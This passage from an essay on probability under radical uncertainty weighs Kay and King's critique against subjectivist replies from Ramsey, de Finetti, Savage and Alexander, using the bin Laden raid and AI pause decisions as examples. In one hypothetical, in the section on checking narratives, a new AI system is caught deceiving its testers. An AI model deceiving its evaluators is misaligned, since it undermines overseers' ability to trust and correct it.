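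Kay (2022), in *Ergodicity*, matches small worlds to "puzzles" and large worlds to "mysteries", a distinction he credits to the intelligence scholar Gregory Treverton. A puzzle has an answer, even if nobody has found it yet, while a mystery has no definite answer because it depends on how a large number of factors, some of them unknown, will interact. Smithsonian Magazine's *Risks and Riddles* states that people can only "frame" a mystery, by identifying the factors that matter and how they might combine.

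Faced with a mystery, Kay and King would first ask "What is going on here?" They would then settle on a reference narrative, a realistic story of how a plan should unfold. They define risk as anything that could stop the plan from unfolding that way. They want a plan that can survive such disruptions, even if it isn't the best plan on paper.

Kay adds vagueness as a source of radical uncertainty. The British weather service counts 0.1 millimeters as rain, so a forecast that it will certainly rain somewhere in the country tomorrow doesn't help anyone decide whether to postpone a wedding. Kay makes the same complaint about the forecasting tournaments run by the political scientist Philip Tetlock. Tetlock asks when American airports will next screen 2.3 million travelers on three consecutive days, while airline executives want to know when business will return to normal. A question about whether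 an AI treaty will be signed has this problem too, since a minister probably cares more about whether the other side will really hold back.

### Where the conclusion comes from

The fourth step doesn't follow from the first three unless a probability has to describe some process in the world, as von Mises thought. Kay seems to hold something like this view. He allows someone to say that Philadelphia is "likely" to be the capital of Pennsylvania, but calls a probability of 0.7 meaningless, because Philadelphia either is the capital or it isn't. The same reasoning would rule out a probability for whether a card lying face down is the ace of spades, yet Kay accepts probabilities for cards. He could answer that shuffling is a known process, but that just repeats the first step.

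Kay also makes a weaker claim in *Ergodicity*, that rational people who know little don't have such probabilities, "or if they do hold sensibly do not act on" them. The first half is claim (a), that no such probability exists. The second half is closer to claim (c), though Kay is talking about people in general rather than governments. Showing that people do have credences about one-off events would refute the first half but not the second.

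### The decision to raid Abbottabad

Kay and King repeatedly return to Barack Obama's 2011 decision to send Navy SEALs after Osama bin Laden. Kay's account in *The Point Of Probabilities* begins with the intelligence failures before the invasion of Iraq. After those failures, US agencies had to advise the president in a more structured way, and they expected analysts to state their confidence as a probability.

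By the spring of 2011, American intelligence had followed a man who might have been bin Laden's former courier to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The man had said on the phone that he was "with the same people as before". Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) note in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that much of the evidence would also have fitted a compound belonging to another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse.

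The leader of the CIA team, known as "John", was 95% sure that bin Laden was there. Most of the others said about 80%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%, and some said 40% or even 30%. The lowest figure came from a "Red Team" whose job was to argue against the prevailing view. They were all looking at the same intelligence, and Morell attributed the differences to past experience. He had worked on the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

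"This is 50-50," Obama said of the chance that Osama bin Laden was in Abbottabad. "Look guys, this is a flip of the coin." He added that he couldn't base the decision on any greater certainty than that. He chose between a raid and a missile strike. The strike would risk no American lives but might never prove who had been inside. In *Obama was ‘50-50’ certain about OBL’s presence in Abbottabad*, a newspaper report on Obama's memoir, Ahmad (2020) says that the CIA director favored the raid, Hillary Clinton called it a "51–49 call", and Joe Biden opposed it. Obama ordered the raid, and the SEALs found bin Laden and killed him.

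Kay and King say that Obama was admitting he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not stating a probability of 0.5. They point to a later interview in which he complained of getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Friedman and Zeckhauser think he did conclude that the odds were about even, and that he was wrong.

The record doesn't settle this. Obama's remark that he had no "greater certainty than that" seems to treat 50-50 as an amount of certainty, which favors Friedman and Zeckhauser. In the same interview, quoted in Wei's *Real life probability quiz*, Obama also said that he was used to people offering him probabilities, so his complaint was about this discussion rather than about numbers in general. His memoir suggests a third reading. *John Kay and Mervyn King*, an academic review by Cassam (2021), recommends reading the memoir alongside Kay and King's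 account. According to Ahmad, "50-50 call" in the memoir describes the final review of the options. In *America hadn't forgotten*, Ben Rhodes, an Obama adviser, likewise remembers him calling the decision a "50/50 proposition". In that sense, 50-50 is a measure of how close the choice was after counting the danger to the SEALs and to relations with Pakistan.

### What to do with four different numbers

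Friedman and Zeckhauser think that a decision maker who hears several estimates should combine them, giving more weight to the more credible ones. They compare the situation to drawing a marble from one of two urns without knowing which is which. In one urn 40% of the marbles are red, and in the other 80%. The chance of drawing red is:

1/2 × 40% + 1/2 × 80% = 60%

If the higher estimate seems twice as credible as the lower, the answer is 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 40%, or about 67%. An official who hears "somewhere between 40% and 80%" and has to act at once should act as if the probability were 60%. In their view, a range always implies a single number, whether or not anyone states it.

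The average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%. Friedman and Zeckhauser would give the Red Team less weight, because it was told to be skeptical. So they think Obama's 50% was too low, and suspect that he lowered it out of caution. They argue that caution should affect the judgment of how bad a failed raid would be, not the judgment of whether bin Laden was home.

Averaging works only if everyone has seen the same evidence. In their example, two analysts both start with a 5% probability that a country will attack its neighbor. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but someone who knew both facts should be more worried than either analyst. If the two clues are independent, Bayes's rule gives a combined probability of about 84%.

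They also want analysts to say how far an estimate could move, which they call its responsiveness. Suppose analysts put bin Laden's presence at 70% and have used up their sources, so that in a month they expect to be somewhere between 60% and 80%. Now suppose instead that within the month they have a 15% chance of proving he isn't there, a 35% chance of proving he is, and a 50% chance of learning nothing. The estimate today is the same:

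0.15 × 0 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7

But the president has much more reason to wait in the second case. An official could apply Keynes's idea of the weight of evidence in this way.

Whether the gap between 50% and 69% mattered depends on the stakes. If raiding the wrong house would have done as much harm as catching bin Laden did good, the raid was worth ordering at any probability above 50%, so the decision was a toss-up at Obama's 50% and fairly easy at 69%. If the harm would have been three times as great, the raid was worth ordering only above 75%, and neither estimate was high enough.

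Kay and King's favorite example, whether bin Laden was in the compound, is a weak one for their argument. By Kay's own definition this was a puzzle, because it had two possible answers, one of them was already true, and everyone would agree on it once they knew. The mystery was what would happen after American helicopters entered Pakistan. The planners worried about Pakistani fighter jets, police surrounding the compound and bin Laden hiding in a safe room, and nobody could be sure the list was complete. Kay and King's argument is strongest in cases like this, where people can't define all the possible answers, and Friedman and Zeckhauser explicitly leave those cases aside.

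### Another outcome, 3%

Tom Chivers, who reviewed the book for UnHerd, thinks forecasters can handle incomplete lists of outcomes well. His example is a set of forecasts from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project for Bolivia's 2020 presidential election, which gave Luis Arce 31%, Jeanine Áñez 27%, Carlos Mesa 23%, Luis Camacho 16% and "someone else or another outcome" 3%. Chivers grants that 3% may be too low, but calls that an empirical question.

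He seems right that an unlisted outcome can have a probability. Statisticians estimate such probabilities from how often surprises have occurred. A naturalist who has caught 200 beetles, ten of them the only specimens of their species in the collection, can put the chance that the next beetle is a new species at roughly 10/200, or 5%, without any idea of what it will look like. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper 2024) treats this kind of prediction within the standard theory of choice. So the second step of Kay and King's argument is too strong, because although a forecaster needs a list that covers everything, adding "anything else" is enough to complete one.

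Forecasters can use an "anything else" category because they only have to say whether it will happen. A ticket that pays a dollar if none of the four candidates wins pays the same dollar whoever wins instead. Someone making a decision also has to know what the outcome would be worth.

Suppose a mining company has to sign a contract in Bolivia before the election. To use invented figures, the contract is worth $10 million on average if one of the four named candidates wins. Its expected value is then:

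0.97 × $10 million + 0.03 × V

where V is what the contract is worth if something else happens. The company has a probability for "something else" but no V, so it has no expected value. It can work backward, though. The total is positive unless V is a loss of more than about $323 million. If the company is investing $200 million and can't lose more than that, it can sign without knowing what the other outcome might be.

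The company can manage because its losses are limited, as they are in many ordinary decisions. Decisions about advanced AI are different, at least if the people who expect it to change nearly everything are right. An outcome that nobody has thought of could be better or worse than anything on the list, and both racing and pausing could lead to such outcomes. A government that assigns 3% to "something else" under each policy still can't compare the policies without assuming that the unforeseen outcomes of each are worth about the same.

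### Unawareness

In *Cluelessness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) calls this problem unawareness. People haven't thought of some of the possible consequences of their actions, and have only a rough idea of many others. He argues that people who want to do what is best for everyone, however distant in space or time, need a reason to prefer one action on that ground. They must have some reason to expect that they would still prefer it if they could add up all the consequences, and their idea of the consequences is too rough to provide one. He concludes that concern for everyone's good gives no reason to prefer any action to any other, even when one of them is working to reduce the risks of AI.

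DiGiovanni argues that any value chosen for the "something else" category to finish the calculation would be arbitrary, since nothing favors it over many others. This is Kay and King's complaint about invented numbers, applied to values instead of probabilities, and I find it hard to see how Chivers's 3% would help.

DiGiovanni rejects the most natural response, which is to assume that the unforeseen good and bad consequences cancel. Not knowing which way they lean, he argues, is different from knowing that they balance. Someone who discovers an unexpected way for a pause to backfire should treat it as some evidence about what else is still hidden, and can then no longer assume a balance. Critics also object that people overlook things in everyday decisions without being clueless about them. He answers that everyday decisions, unlike judgments about the whole future, rarely depend on how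 one fills in the missing details.

His conclusion is sweeping partly because the goal is so large. A government that mainly wants its citizens alive, free and reasonably prosperous in thirty years has far fewer consequences to consider. Unawareness is also less of a problem for outcomes that have much the same value however they come about. Human extinction is about equally bad whether or not anyone foresaw the cause, so unimagined causes affect only its probability. "No extinction" covers everything from a golden age to a permanent tyranny, so its value depends heavily on which future occurs. Unawareness therefore undermines a full expected-value calculation for racing or pausing more than it undermines a stated probability of extinction.

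People can also find some of the outcomes they haven't imagined by looking for them. *Anticipating Surprises by Expanding a Risk Assessment's Possibility Space Into the Unknown* recounts how Queen Elizabeth II asked professors at the London School of Economics in 2008 why nobody had seen the financial crisis coming. Two of them later blamed a failure of "collective imagination". Other economists thought this was too lenient, because the profession had paid too little attention to historical precedents.

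### A process that keeps changing

Kay's best evidence for the first step comes from the same crisis. Lenders believed past data could predict mortgage defaults, so they offered mortgages to borrowers unlike those in the data, and the predictions failed. He calls this reflexivity, meaning that beliefs about a process change the process. He also says that if people had foreseen the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, it would not have happened as it did.

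AI development fits this pattern closely. A long run of harmless releases encourages companies to give the next system more access and less supervision, so the record comes from conditions that no longer hold. A frightening forecast could reduce the risk by pushing governments to act. The institutions are changing too, as the slowdown commitments and the US-China talks of September 2026 illustrate.

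Change doesn't always rule out probabilities. Death rates have fallen for generations, and actuaries handle this by projecting the trend. A forecaster can similarly project how capable AI systems will be in a year or two. It is harder to estimate how likely people are to lose control of a system more capable than any so far, because nobody has observed a case and so there is no trend to project.

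The first step of Kay and King's argument holds up well for AI, but it rules out only probabilities that come from records of a stable process. It doesn't show that a judgment made without such records is empty.

*Review of the book John Kay and Mervyn King, Radical Uncertainty*, by an academic, argues that Kay and King sometimes get the mathematics wrong. It objects that they criticize a financial executive for saying, correctly, that a price had moved by 25 times its standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies. The objection is fair, since prices can move that much. But a model that treats such a move as practically impossible is wrong if the move happens, so Kay and King's larger complaint about bankers still holds.

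### Checking a story

If people replace probabilities with reference narratives, they need some way to find out when a narrative is wrong. Chivers thinks Kay and King make this harder. A pundit who says a recession is "likely" might mean 10% or 90%, so no outcome can show that the pundit was wrong. Forecasters who use numbers can check whether the things they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

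But that check takes many forecasts, so it can't show that a single 20% forecast of an AI treaty was wrong. For one event, a definite story can be easier to refute than a probability. If someone's plans rested on the story that the two governments would never sign, a signed treaty would prove that story wrong.

People can often adjust a narrative to fit whatever happens. Suppose a developer catches a new system deceiving its testers and delays the release. People who favor racing can say that the safeguards work, and people who favor pausing can say that the next system might not get caught. Kay and King know that narratives go wrong. They blame the failures in Iraq partly on officials who didn't allow enough challenge to the prevailing narrative, and BCG Henderson Institute's *Radical Uncertainty with John Kay* recommends challenging reference narratives. But they have no equivalent of the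 forecaster's score to show whether the challenge was good enough. *The role of conviction and narrative in decision-making under radical uncertainty* uses interviews with 52 asset managers to describe their work, but this doesn't show that narratives lead to good decisions.

R-bloggers' *Reading 'Radical Uncertainty'* tries to score the two approaches against each other. In its example, three events have true probabilities of 1/30, 2/30 and 27/30, but observers have seen only the first two and don't know about the third. One observer uses past frequencies and gives the known events probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The other follows Kay and King, giving half the probability to the likelier known event and reserving half for the unknown. The score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors, with the reserved half counted as a guess at an event that never happens. The first observer scores −0.26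 and the second −0.25, a slight advantage for Kay and King's approach.

But the first observer could also reserve half the probability for surprises, giving the known events 1/6 and 1/3. That scores −0.15, which is better than both earlier scores. In this example the benefit comes from leaving room for surprise, and a person can do that with numbers at least as well as with a story.

Kay and King would probably say that scores miss the point, because what matters is a plan that survives surprises. Kay recommends building systems in separate parts, so one failure doesn't bring down the rest, and keeping more in reserve than seems necessary. This is good advice for banks and supply chains, but no plan is robust against everything. A pause protects against losing control of a powerful system but leaves a country more exposed to a rival that doesn't pause, while racing does the reverse. Anyone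 choosing between them has to judge which danger is more serious, which depends partly on how likely each one is.

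## The subjectivist reply: degrees of belief, bets and choices that cannot be avoided

Someone who judges one danger more likely than another already holds something like a probability, even if they don't attach a number to it. Subjectivists build their reply on this idea, which Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy developed independently in the 1920s. Ramsey wrote his essay *Truth and Probability* in 1926, but it appeared only in 1931, after his death and a year after de Finetti began publishing.

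### Ramsey: belief as readiness to act

Ramsey could not perceive the relations of support on which Keynes's theory rests, and he found the pattern of agreement about them odd. Everyone gives a coin a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, though nobody can say exactly what evidence the 1/2 rests on. Yet nobody claims to know the logical relation between the simplest pairs of statements, such as "this is red" and "that is blue", where it should be easiest to see. Gillies notes in *The subjective theory* that Keynes could have accused a lesser critic of lacking logical intuition, but hardly Ramsey, a brilliant logician. Gillies also distrusts such intuition in general, because it led Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, to accept a principle from which a contradiction follows in a few lines.

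Ramsey still had to explain what the number measures. He rejected strength of feeling, because people feel almost nothing about the things they are surest of. Someone biting into a slice of bread is very confident that it isn't poisoned but has no feeling of confidence. Ramsey concluded that the degree of a belief is the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. He also thought it was basically sound to measure this by the old method of offering bets and finding the lowest odds the person will take. In his view people bet all the time without noticing, as when they go to the station and so bet that a train will run.

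Suppose, with invented figures, that catching the train is worth $30 to a traveler and a wasted trip costs her $10. Going is worthwhile if

p × $30 > (1 − p) × $10

which means that p, her degree of belief that the train will run, is above 1/4. Nothing in this calculation requires any other trains. She could use it for the only train that will ever leave that station, and in the same way an official could use it for a treaty that two governments will either sign or not.

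People obviously don't do such calculations on the way to the station. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey stopped treating the theory as psychology and treated it as a condition of consistency for people who act to maximize expected value. *The Next Swan*, an essay on his philosophy, also points out that he judged beliefs both by their coherence, meaning how a person's degrees of belief fit together, and by their reliability, meaning whether the habits that produce them tend to produce beliefs that turn out right. Most of the rest of this dispute depends on that distinction.

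### De Finetti and the price of a treaty

De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, started from a case very like Knight's manufacturer. A budget for a new factory rests on conjectures about costs and sales. Someone could draw up an arithmetically perfect budget for a factory that builds a car in an hour for 30 liras and sells it for 100,000, but nobody would invest, because nobody would believe the figures. De Finetti thought a believable budget need not resemble those of existing businesses. If conditions for the new business seem likely to differ from those of earlier ones, a sensible planner uses the likely conditions and ignores the usual ones.

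Knight would have agreed that manufacturers do this. He denied only that the resulting judgment has an objective chance of being right, whereas de Finetti denied that anything has an objective chance. The preface to the 1974 edition of de Finetti's main book, which Eric-Jan Wagenmakers annotates in *Probability Does Not Exist*, states in capitals that probability does not exist and groups objective probability with phlogiston, fairies and witches. De Finetti meant that a probability expresses a person's uncertainty, which can be about the future, a badly recorded past, or digits of π that the person hasn't computed. So he applied claim (a), that no such probability exists, to every objective probability, including those for dice and insurance, but he still used probabilities for everything.

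He also thought that von Mises's limiting frequency failed even for the repeated events it was meant to describe. The limit of an endless sequence doesn't change if someone alters the first billion cases, and those are the only cases anyone will ever deal with. Suppose infant mortality keeps falling toward zero. The limiting frequency of death is then zero, but an insurer who charged nothing for this year's policies would lose money.

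De Finetti's fair price for a bet has to hold for buying and selling alike, and somebody else chooses which. Take two tickets. One pays $1 if the United States and China sign an AI treaty by 2030, and the other pays $1 if they don't. Suppose someone prices "signed" at $0.30 and "not signed" at $0.80. An opponent sells him both:

cost: $0.30 + $0.80 = $1.10
return, whatever happens: $1.00

He loses ten cents whether or not there is a treaty, and on a thousand pairs he loses $100. If he lowers "not signed" to $0.60, the opponent buys both tickets from him for $0.90 and collects $1. He avoids a certain loss only if the two prices add up to exactly $1. Unlike the Lloyd's broker of 1912, who only sold, he has to buy or sell as the opponent chooses.

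Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, two mathematicians proved in 1955 that nobody can make such a book, from a finite number of bets, against a person whose betting prices obey the axioms of probability. The encyclopedia also lists reasons to be unimpressed by Dutch book arguments. A person whose prices violate the axioms can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever opponent. A careless opponent might take the wrong side of the bets and give him a certain gain.

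These objections work if the trouble with incoherent prices is that they lose the bettor money. Ramsey and de Finetti thought the trouble was inconsistency, and that seems the better reading. The two tickets together always pay exactly a dollar, so somebody who values them at $1.10 puts two different prices on the same dollar, and he makes that mistake even if he never places a bet.

Coherence requires little beyond this, and *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* reports that many physicists and forensic scientists suspect the view permits any opinion at all. De Finetti compared probability theory to logic, which lets people conclude that Socrates is a snake from the premises that he is a tree and that trees are snakes. But he didn't think all opinions were equally good. Gillies says that de Finetti had his students quote betting prices on Italian football matches and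 invited the porter to join in. The porter nearly always did best, because he knew more about football.

### Buying low and selling high

De Finetti assumes that a bettor has a single price for each ticket, so if he won't buy at $0.30, he must be willing to sell at $0.30. Hájek states this assumption before relaxing it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* credits the statistician C. A. B. Smith with questioning it in 1961. Stock exchange dealers don't meet it, since they quote one price for buying and another for selling.

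Suppose a forecaster buys "signed" tickets only below $0.20 and sells them only above $0.60. Between those prices she does nothing. An opponent who wants to trap her gets her to buy b tickets and sell s of them, at prices as bad for her as she allows, so just about $0.20 and $0.60. Her result is then roughly:

treaty signed: 0.8b − 0.4s
treaty not signed: 0.6s − 0.2b

The opponent needs s to be more than twice b to make her lose if the treaty is signed, and less than a third of b to make her lose if it isn't. These conditions can't both hold, so no combination of trades guarantees a loss. Tickets on "not signed" don't help him, because buying one for $0.40 is equivalent to selling a "signed" ticket for $0.60.

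Smith's idea, which Peter Walley later built into a full theory, leads to a version of the betting argument with weaker premises and a weaker conclusion, both of which Keynes can accept. In general, people who avoid certain loss have beliefs that fit some set of probabilities, which may contain more than one. The argument therefore rules out the man's ticket prices of $0.30 and $0.80, but it allows a forecaster to put the probability of the treaty somewhere between 20% and 60%.

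Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, explains why it is unreasonable to require a bettor to buy and sell a bet at the same price. An urn holds 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 70 are yellow or blue in unknown proportion. An extremely cautious bettor would pay nothing for a ticket that pays $1 if a yellow marble is drawn, since there may be no yellow marbles, and nothing for the same ticket on blue. By de Finetti's rule she must then be willing to sell either ticket for $0.10, which is the same as paying $0.90 for "not yellow" and $0.90 for "not blue". She would also pay $0.60 for "not red", since 70 of the 100 marbles are not red. The three tickets cost her $2.40. Whatever color is drawn, exactly two of them pay, so she gets $2.00 and loses $0.40.

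Bradley doesn't recommend being that cautious. He objects that the rule treats her as if she had strong evidence against yellow, when she declined to bet on it because she had little evidence. Experiments show that many people in such cases prefer betting on red to betting on yellow, but are indifferent between yellow and blue. No probabilities fit these preferences, because yellow and blue would each have to be below 30%, and together they make up 70 of the 100 marbles.

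A defender of the single price can say that a bettor forced to name one would have to obey the axioms or lose. Bradley grants this but replies that a forced price doesn't measure what she believes. If she were forced to bet at prices of only $0 or $1, she would have to act as if she were certain of everything, and nobody would conclude that she was.

### Savage's theorem

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) supports the single number without any bookmaker. As *On rereading Savage* (2021) sets out, de Finetti's bets give probabilities only to someone who takes the value of money for granted, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had derived a scale of value in 1947 by taking probabilities for granted. Savage derived both together from a person's preferences among actions. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, give his main conditions exactly.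 In words:

- She can rank any two actions, and if she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.
- If two actions have the same result should some event occur, that shared result makes no difference to which one she prefers. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- Swapping a result for a better one improves an action, unless she regards the event in question as practically impossible.
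- Which of two events she would rather bet on doesn't depend on what the prize is.
- There is at least one result that she prefers to another.
- If she prefers one action to another, she can split the possibilities so finely that changing the result in any one piece leaves her preference as it was.

Savage proved that a person who meets these conditions ranks actions as if she assigned a probability to each event and a utility to each result, then compared the actions by expected utility. Only one set of probabilities fits her rankings. Abdellaoui and Wakker call the last condition technical and show that weaker conditions can replace it.

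The last condition gives exact numbers. Suppose an official would rather win a prize if the treaty is signed than if three coin tosses all land heads, which has a chance of 1/8. She would rather win it if two tosses both land heads, a chance of 1/4, than if the treaty is signed. Her probability for the treaty is then between 12.5% and 25%. Four tosses have 16 equally likely results, and if she prefers a bet on the treaty to a bet on three of those results, the lower limit rises to 18.75%. More tosses can make the range as narrow as needed. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, concludes that an analysis of this kind is an argument by analogy. It compares the decision to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance, and the comparison may be convincing in one case and not in another.

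The first condition, that a person can rank every pair of actions, matters most for singular events. Suppose the official prefers a bet on the treaty to a bet on five heads in a row, prefers a bet on heads in a single toss to the treaty bet, and has no view on how the treaty bet compares with a bet on two heads in two tosses. Someone could add $5 to either prize in that last pair and she still wouldn't know which to choose, so she isn't indifferent between them. Savage's theorem doesn't apply to her because she doesn't meet the first condition. Yet she is in the same position as the forecaster who buys bets only at a low price and sells them only at a higher one, whom nobody can trap. Saying that she ought to have a complete ranking assumes much of what Keynes denied.

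### Choices that can't be refused

A bettor can decline both sides of a bet, but a government must either pause AI development or let it continue, and leaving companies alone means letting it continue. This leads to the subjectivist's most practical argument, that anyone who acts behaves as though some probability held, so they may as well state it.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made the point with a comic dialogue, which Vaden Masrani quotes in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*. In it, NASA tells the president that a saucer-shaped craft will land in the western United States within 24 hours. The president refuses to alert the military, send linguists or stop an ally from firing a missile at the craft, because he has no model of alien contact. Alexander says a real president would alert the military but not banana plantations, because he thinks aliens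 are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas.

The argument does show that a minister who says AI catastrophe has no probability, and therefore leaves it out of the decision, chooses just as she would if its probability were zero. Kay's suggestion that sensible people don't act on such probabilities has the same problem, because ignoring a danger is also a way of responding to it.

But a few decisions show only a range for the president's probability. Suppose that an alert costs $1 billion, and that being caught unprepared by an attack would cost an extra $1 trillion. The alert is worthwhile if the chance of attack is above 0.1%, so a president who orders it could think the chance is 0.2% or 90%. If he also refuses to evacuate the western states, at a cost of $100 billion, when evacuation would save a further $1 trillion in an attack, he acts as though the chance is below 10%. Together,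 the two decisions place his probability between 0.1% and 10%, and only for an observer who knows how he values each outcome. In Savage's theory, a person's exact probability comes from an unlimited number of comparisons, but no president makes many decisions about one landing.

Acting as if a probability held also does not make it accurate. If the president had alerted the military because an astrologer told him to, his decision would fit the same inequality but would be no evidence about the aliens. Likewise, a government that lets AI development continue acts as though the added danger is too small to justify stopping, given what it wants, but that choice is not a reason to think the danger is small. The argument from forced choice answers claim (a) but not claim (b), that the number isn't reliable.

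### Alexander's defense of stating numbers

Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) relies less on theory and first argues that numbers are clearer than words. Experts might call it very unlikely that people will land on Mars by 2050, but the same words would describe reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, and the three are not equally unlikely. A space agency might plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, but "unlikely" covers both. Words distinguish perhaps four or five levels of probability, compared with about a hundred for whole percentages.

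This seems right as far as it goes. A figure can suggest more precision than the speaker has, but the speaker can round it or give a range. *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, an episode of the Increments podcast, which Masrani hosts with Ben Chugg, raises a different worry. Its notes quote the forecaster Michael Story as saying that during the pandemic Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, found that some of the most useful material he received was qualitative explanations of what was going on, not forecasts. An official facing a new disease wants to know how it spreads and what would slow it down, and she can't learn either from a probability. That is a reason to ask for explanations as well as probabilities, but not a reason to withhold the probabilities.

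Alexander next argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much anyone knows about them. He puts the chance of heads at 50% in three cases: a fair coin, a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process whose results someone has arbitrarily sorted into "heads" and "tails". He says ordinary language works the same way. A philosopher of religion after a lifetime's study and a teenager after two seconds' thought may both say they aren't sure whether God exists, and a listener who cares about the difference can ask how much each has thought about it.

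Keynes made the same distinction between probability and weight, which supports Alexander, but Alexander is too quick to treat the question of weight as optional. He calls probabilities about probabilities an abstruse idea that isn't well defined outside toy cases. Yet Friedman and Zeckhauser's responsiveness, how far an estimate is likely to move in the next month, is well defined and helps a president decide whether to wait. The biased coin also shows why weight matters. Suppose it lands one way 90% of the time, and nobody knows which way. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50%, as with a fair coin, but the chance that the next two tosses match is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, against 50% for the fair coin. Someone who hears only "50%" will misprice a bet that the two tosses match.

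The third part of Alexander's defense uses the example of Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. If they put the chance of a president's impeachment at 17%, that number has properties that 38% lacks. Events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. Other good forecasters arrive at similar numbers. The estimate changes sensibly with the news, and an oil trader who relied on it would do better in the long run than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander thinks it is natural to call such a number the chance of the event happening, but that anyone with a metaphysical objection can call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

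Beating random numbers is a low bar, but the number could also be better than the trader's own estimate, so the argument still holds. The problem comes a sentence later, when Alexander gives his own "shmrobability" of 20% that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 and asks readers to treat it exactly like the others. He justified treating the 17% that way by pointing to its usefulness to traders and how it compares with results. The 20% has the same form, but it may not have those properties.

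### Does total ignorance mean 50%?

Alexander also claims that a person who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%. He says people who find this absurd do so because they know a good deal, for instance that most technologies haven't destroyed the world.

The 50% in his example of an unknown process comes from the labels. If someone assigned "heads" and "tails" to the two results at random, either label is equally likely to be on the favored result, so the probability of "heads" is 50% however lopsided the process is. The example doesn't support him because nobody picked "AI destroys the world" at random from a pair of labels.

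Without that help, the rule has the same fault as Laplace's counting of cases. It gives destruction a probability of 1/2 if the only alternative is "AI doesn't destroy the world", but 1/3 if someone splits that alternative into "people survive but lose control" and "people survive and keep control". De Finetti made the general objection in 1933 that there are no ultimate cases to count, because anyone can split any event further. A person who applied the rule to both lists would buy a ticket on destruction for $0.50 and sell an identical one for $0.33, guaranteeing a loss of 17 cents. So the betting argument, which Alexander's side of the debate relies on, counts against the 50% rule unless something other than ignorance picks out the right list.

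The podcast's hosts think it insane that 50% should mean both "equally likely" and "no idea". Bradley's approach distinguishes these cases, because someone with no evidence would hold every probability from 0 to 1, while someone with a fair coin would hold only 1/2. This describes ignorance more accurately, but it gives no guidance to someone who must act.

Alexander can drop the 50% claim without much loss, since he doesn't think anyone is completely ignorant about AI. His own reasoning starts from how rarely technologies have been catastrophic, then adjusts because AI seems more dangerous than a new way of cracking walnuts. The hard part is deciding how far to adjust, and the 50% claim doesn't help with that.

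### The Popperian objections

Masrani follows Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people make guesses and then criticize them. His essay is part of an exchange of letters with Mauricio, who defends the use of credences. Masrani's first objection is that nobody could make every decision by maximizing expected value. Before calculating, a person has to decide which options to consider, which probabilities to use and how to value the results. If each of those decisions needed its own calculation, the process would never start. Mauricio replies that people are born with some starting values and beliefs, and Masrani accepts that this would end the regress. That leaves the point that thinking can't consist entirely of calculation, which Ramsey had no need to deny.

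Masrani thinks the president would decide about the saucer by coming up with several actions, discarding the silly ones, asking advisers to criticize the rest, and choosing the one that held up best. He gave similar advice to a friend who was wondering whether to quit his job. They looked for other possibilities, such as going part-time or taking leave, where a calculation would have compared quitting with staying. This is good advice, and it corrects a weakness in the examples above, which all begin with a fixed list of options.

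It still relies on judgments of likelihood, though. The president rejects alerting the banana plantations because it "won't accomplish anything", which is a judgment about what aliens are likely to do. If two plans survive every criticism, Masrani says to keep going until only one is left, but the craft lands within 24 hours, so the advisers will end up arguing about which danger is more probable. They can do that without numbers, but their claims will then have the vagueness that Alexander complains about.

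Masrani also argues, like von Mises, that a single event has no objective probability. Good forecasting results don't change this, he says, because they are evidence about the forecaster, not the event. He could learn as much about Alexander's confidence from a pub quiz, where the answers are already settled. De Finetti would have agreed with all of this, so it is no objection to credences. It does count against Alexander's phrase "the chance of the thing happening", if he means a feature of the future beyond what well-informed people should expect.

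The physicist David Deutsch, whom Masrani quotes, suspects that the subjectivist definition of probability is circular. If probability is the belief a rational person should have, and she should have it because otherwise she is *likely* to lose bets, then the definition relies on the idea it is meant to explain. The treaty tickets avoid this problem because the man who pays $1.10 for them is certain to lose. But the objection does threaten the further claim that 17% is a better number than 38%, because that claim rests on what would probably happen to an oil trader over many bets.

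Masrani's strongest objection is to made-up numbers. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord starts from the expert community's view that AI has roughly an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the coming century. Masrani imagines replying that he too is an expert and that the chance is 0.00001%, after which a third expert claims it is a thousand times greater than one half. Masrani says nobody has learned anything from this exchange.

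Coherence rules out the third expert's figure, because no probability can exceed 1, but it doesn't rule out the second's. Alexander answers that a stated probability reports the conclusion of someone's reasoning and isn't meant to replace that reasoning. People who mention that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gives a 20% chance of AI catastrophe are pointing to his reasons, which a skeptic can read, much as people who mention what climatologists believe are pointing to theirs. The problem with Masrani's 0.00001%, on this account, is that he has no reasons for it, and "almost certainly not" would have been just as empty. A doubter can at least examine Ord's figure by asking who the experts were and how often people like them have been right.

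## What a forecaster's record can show about an event with no precedent

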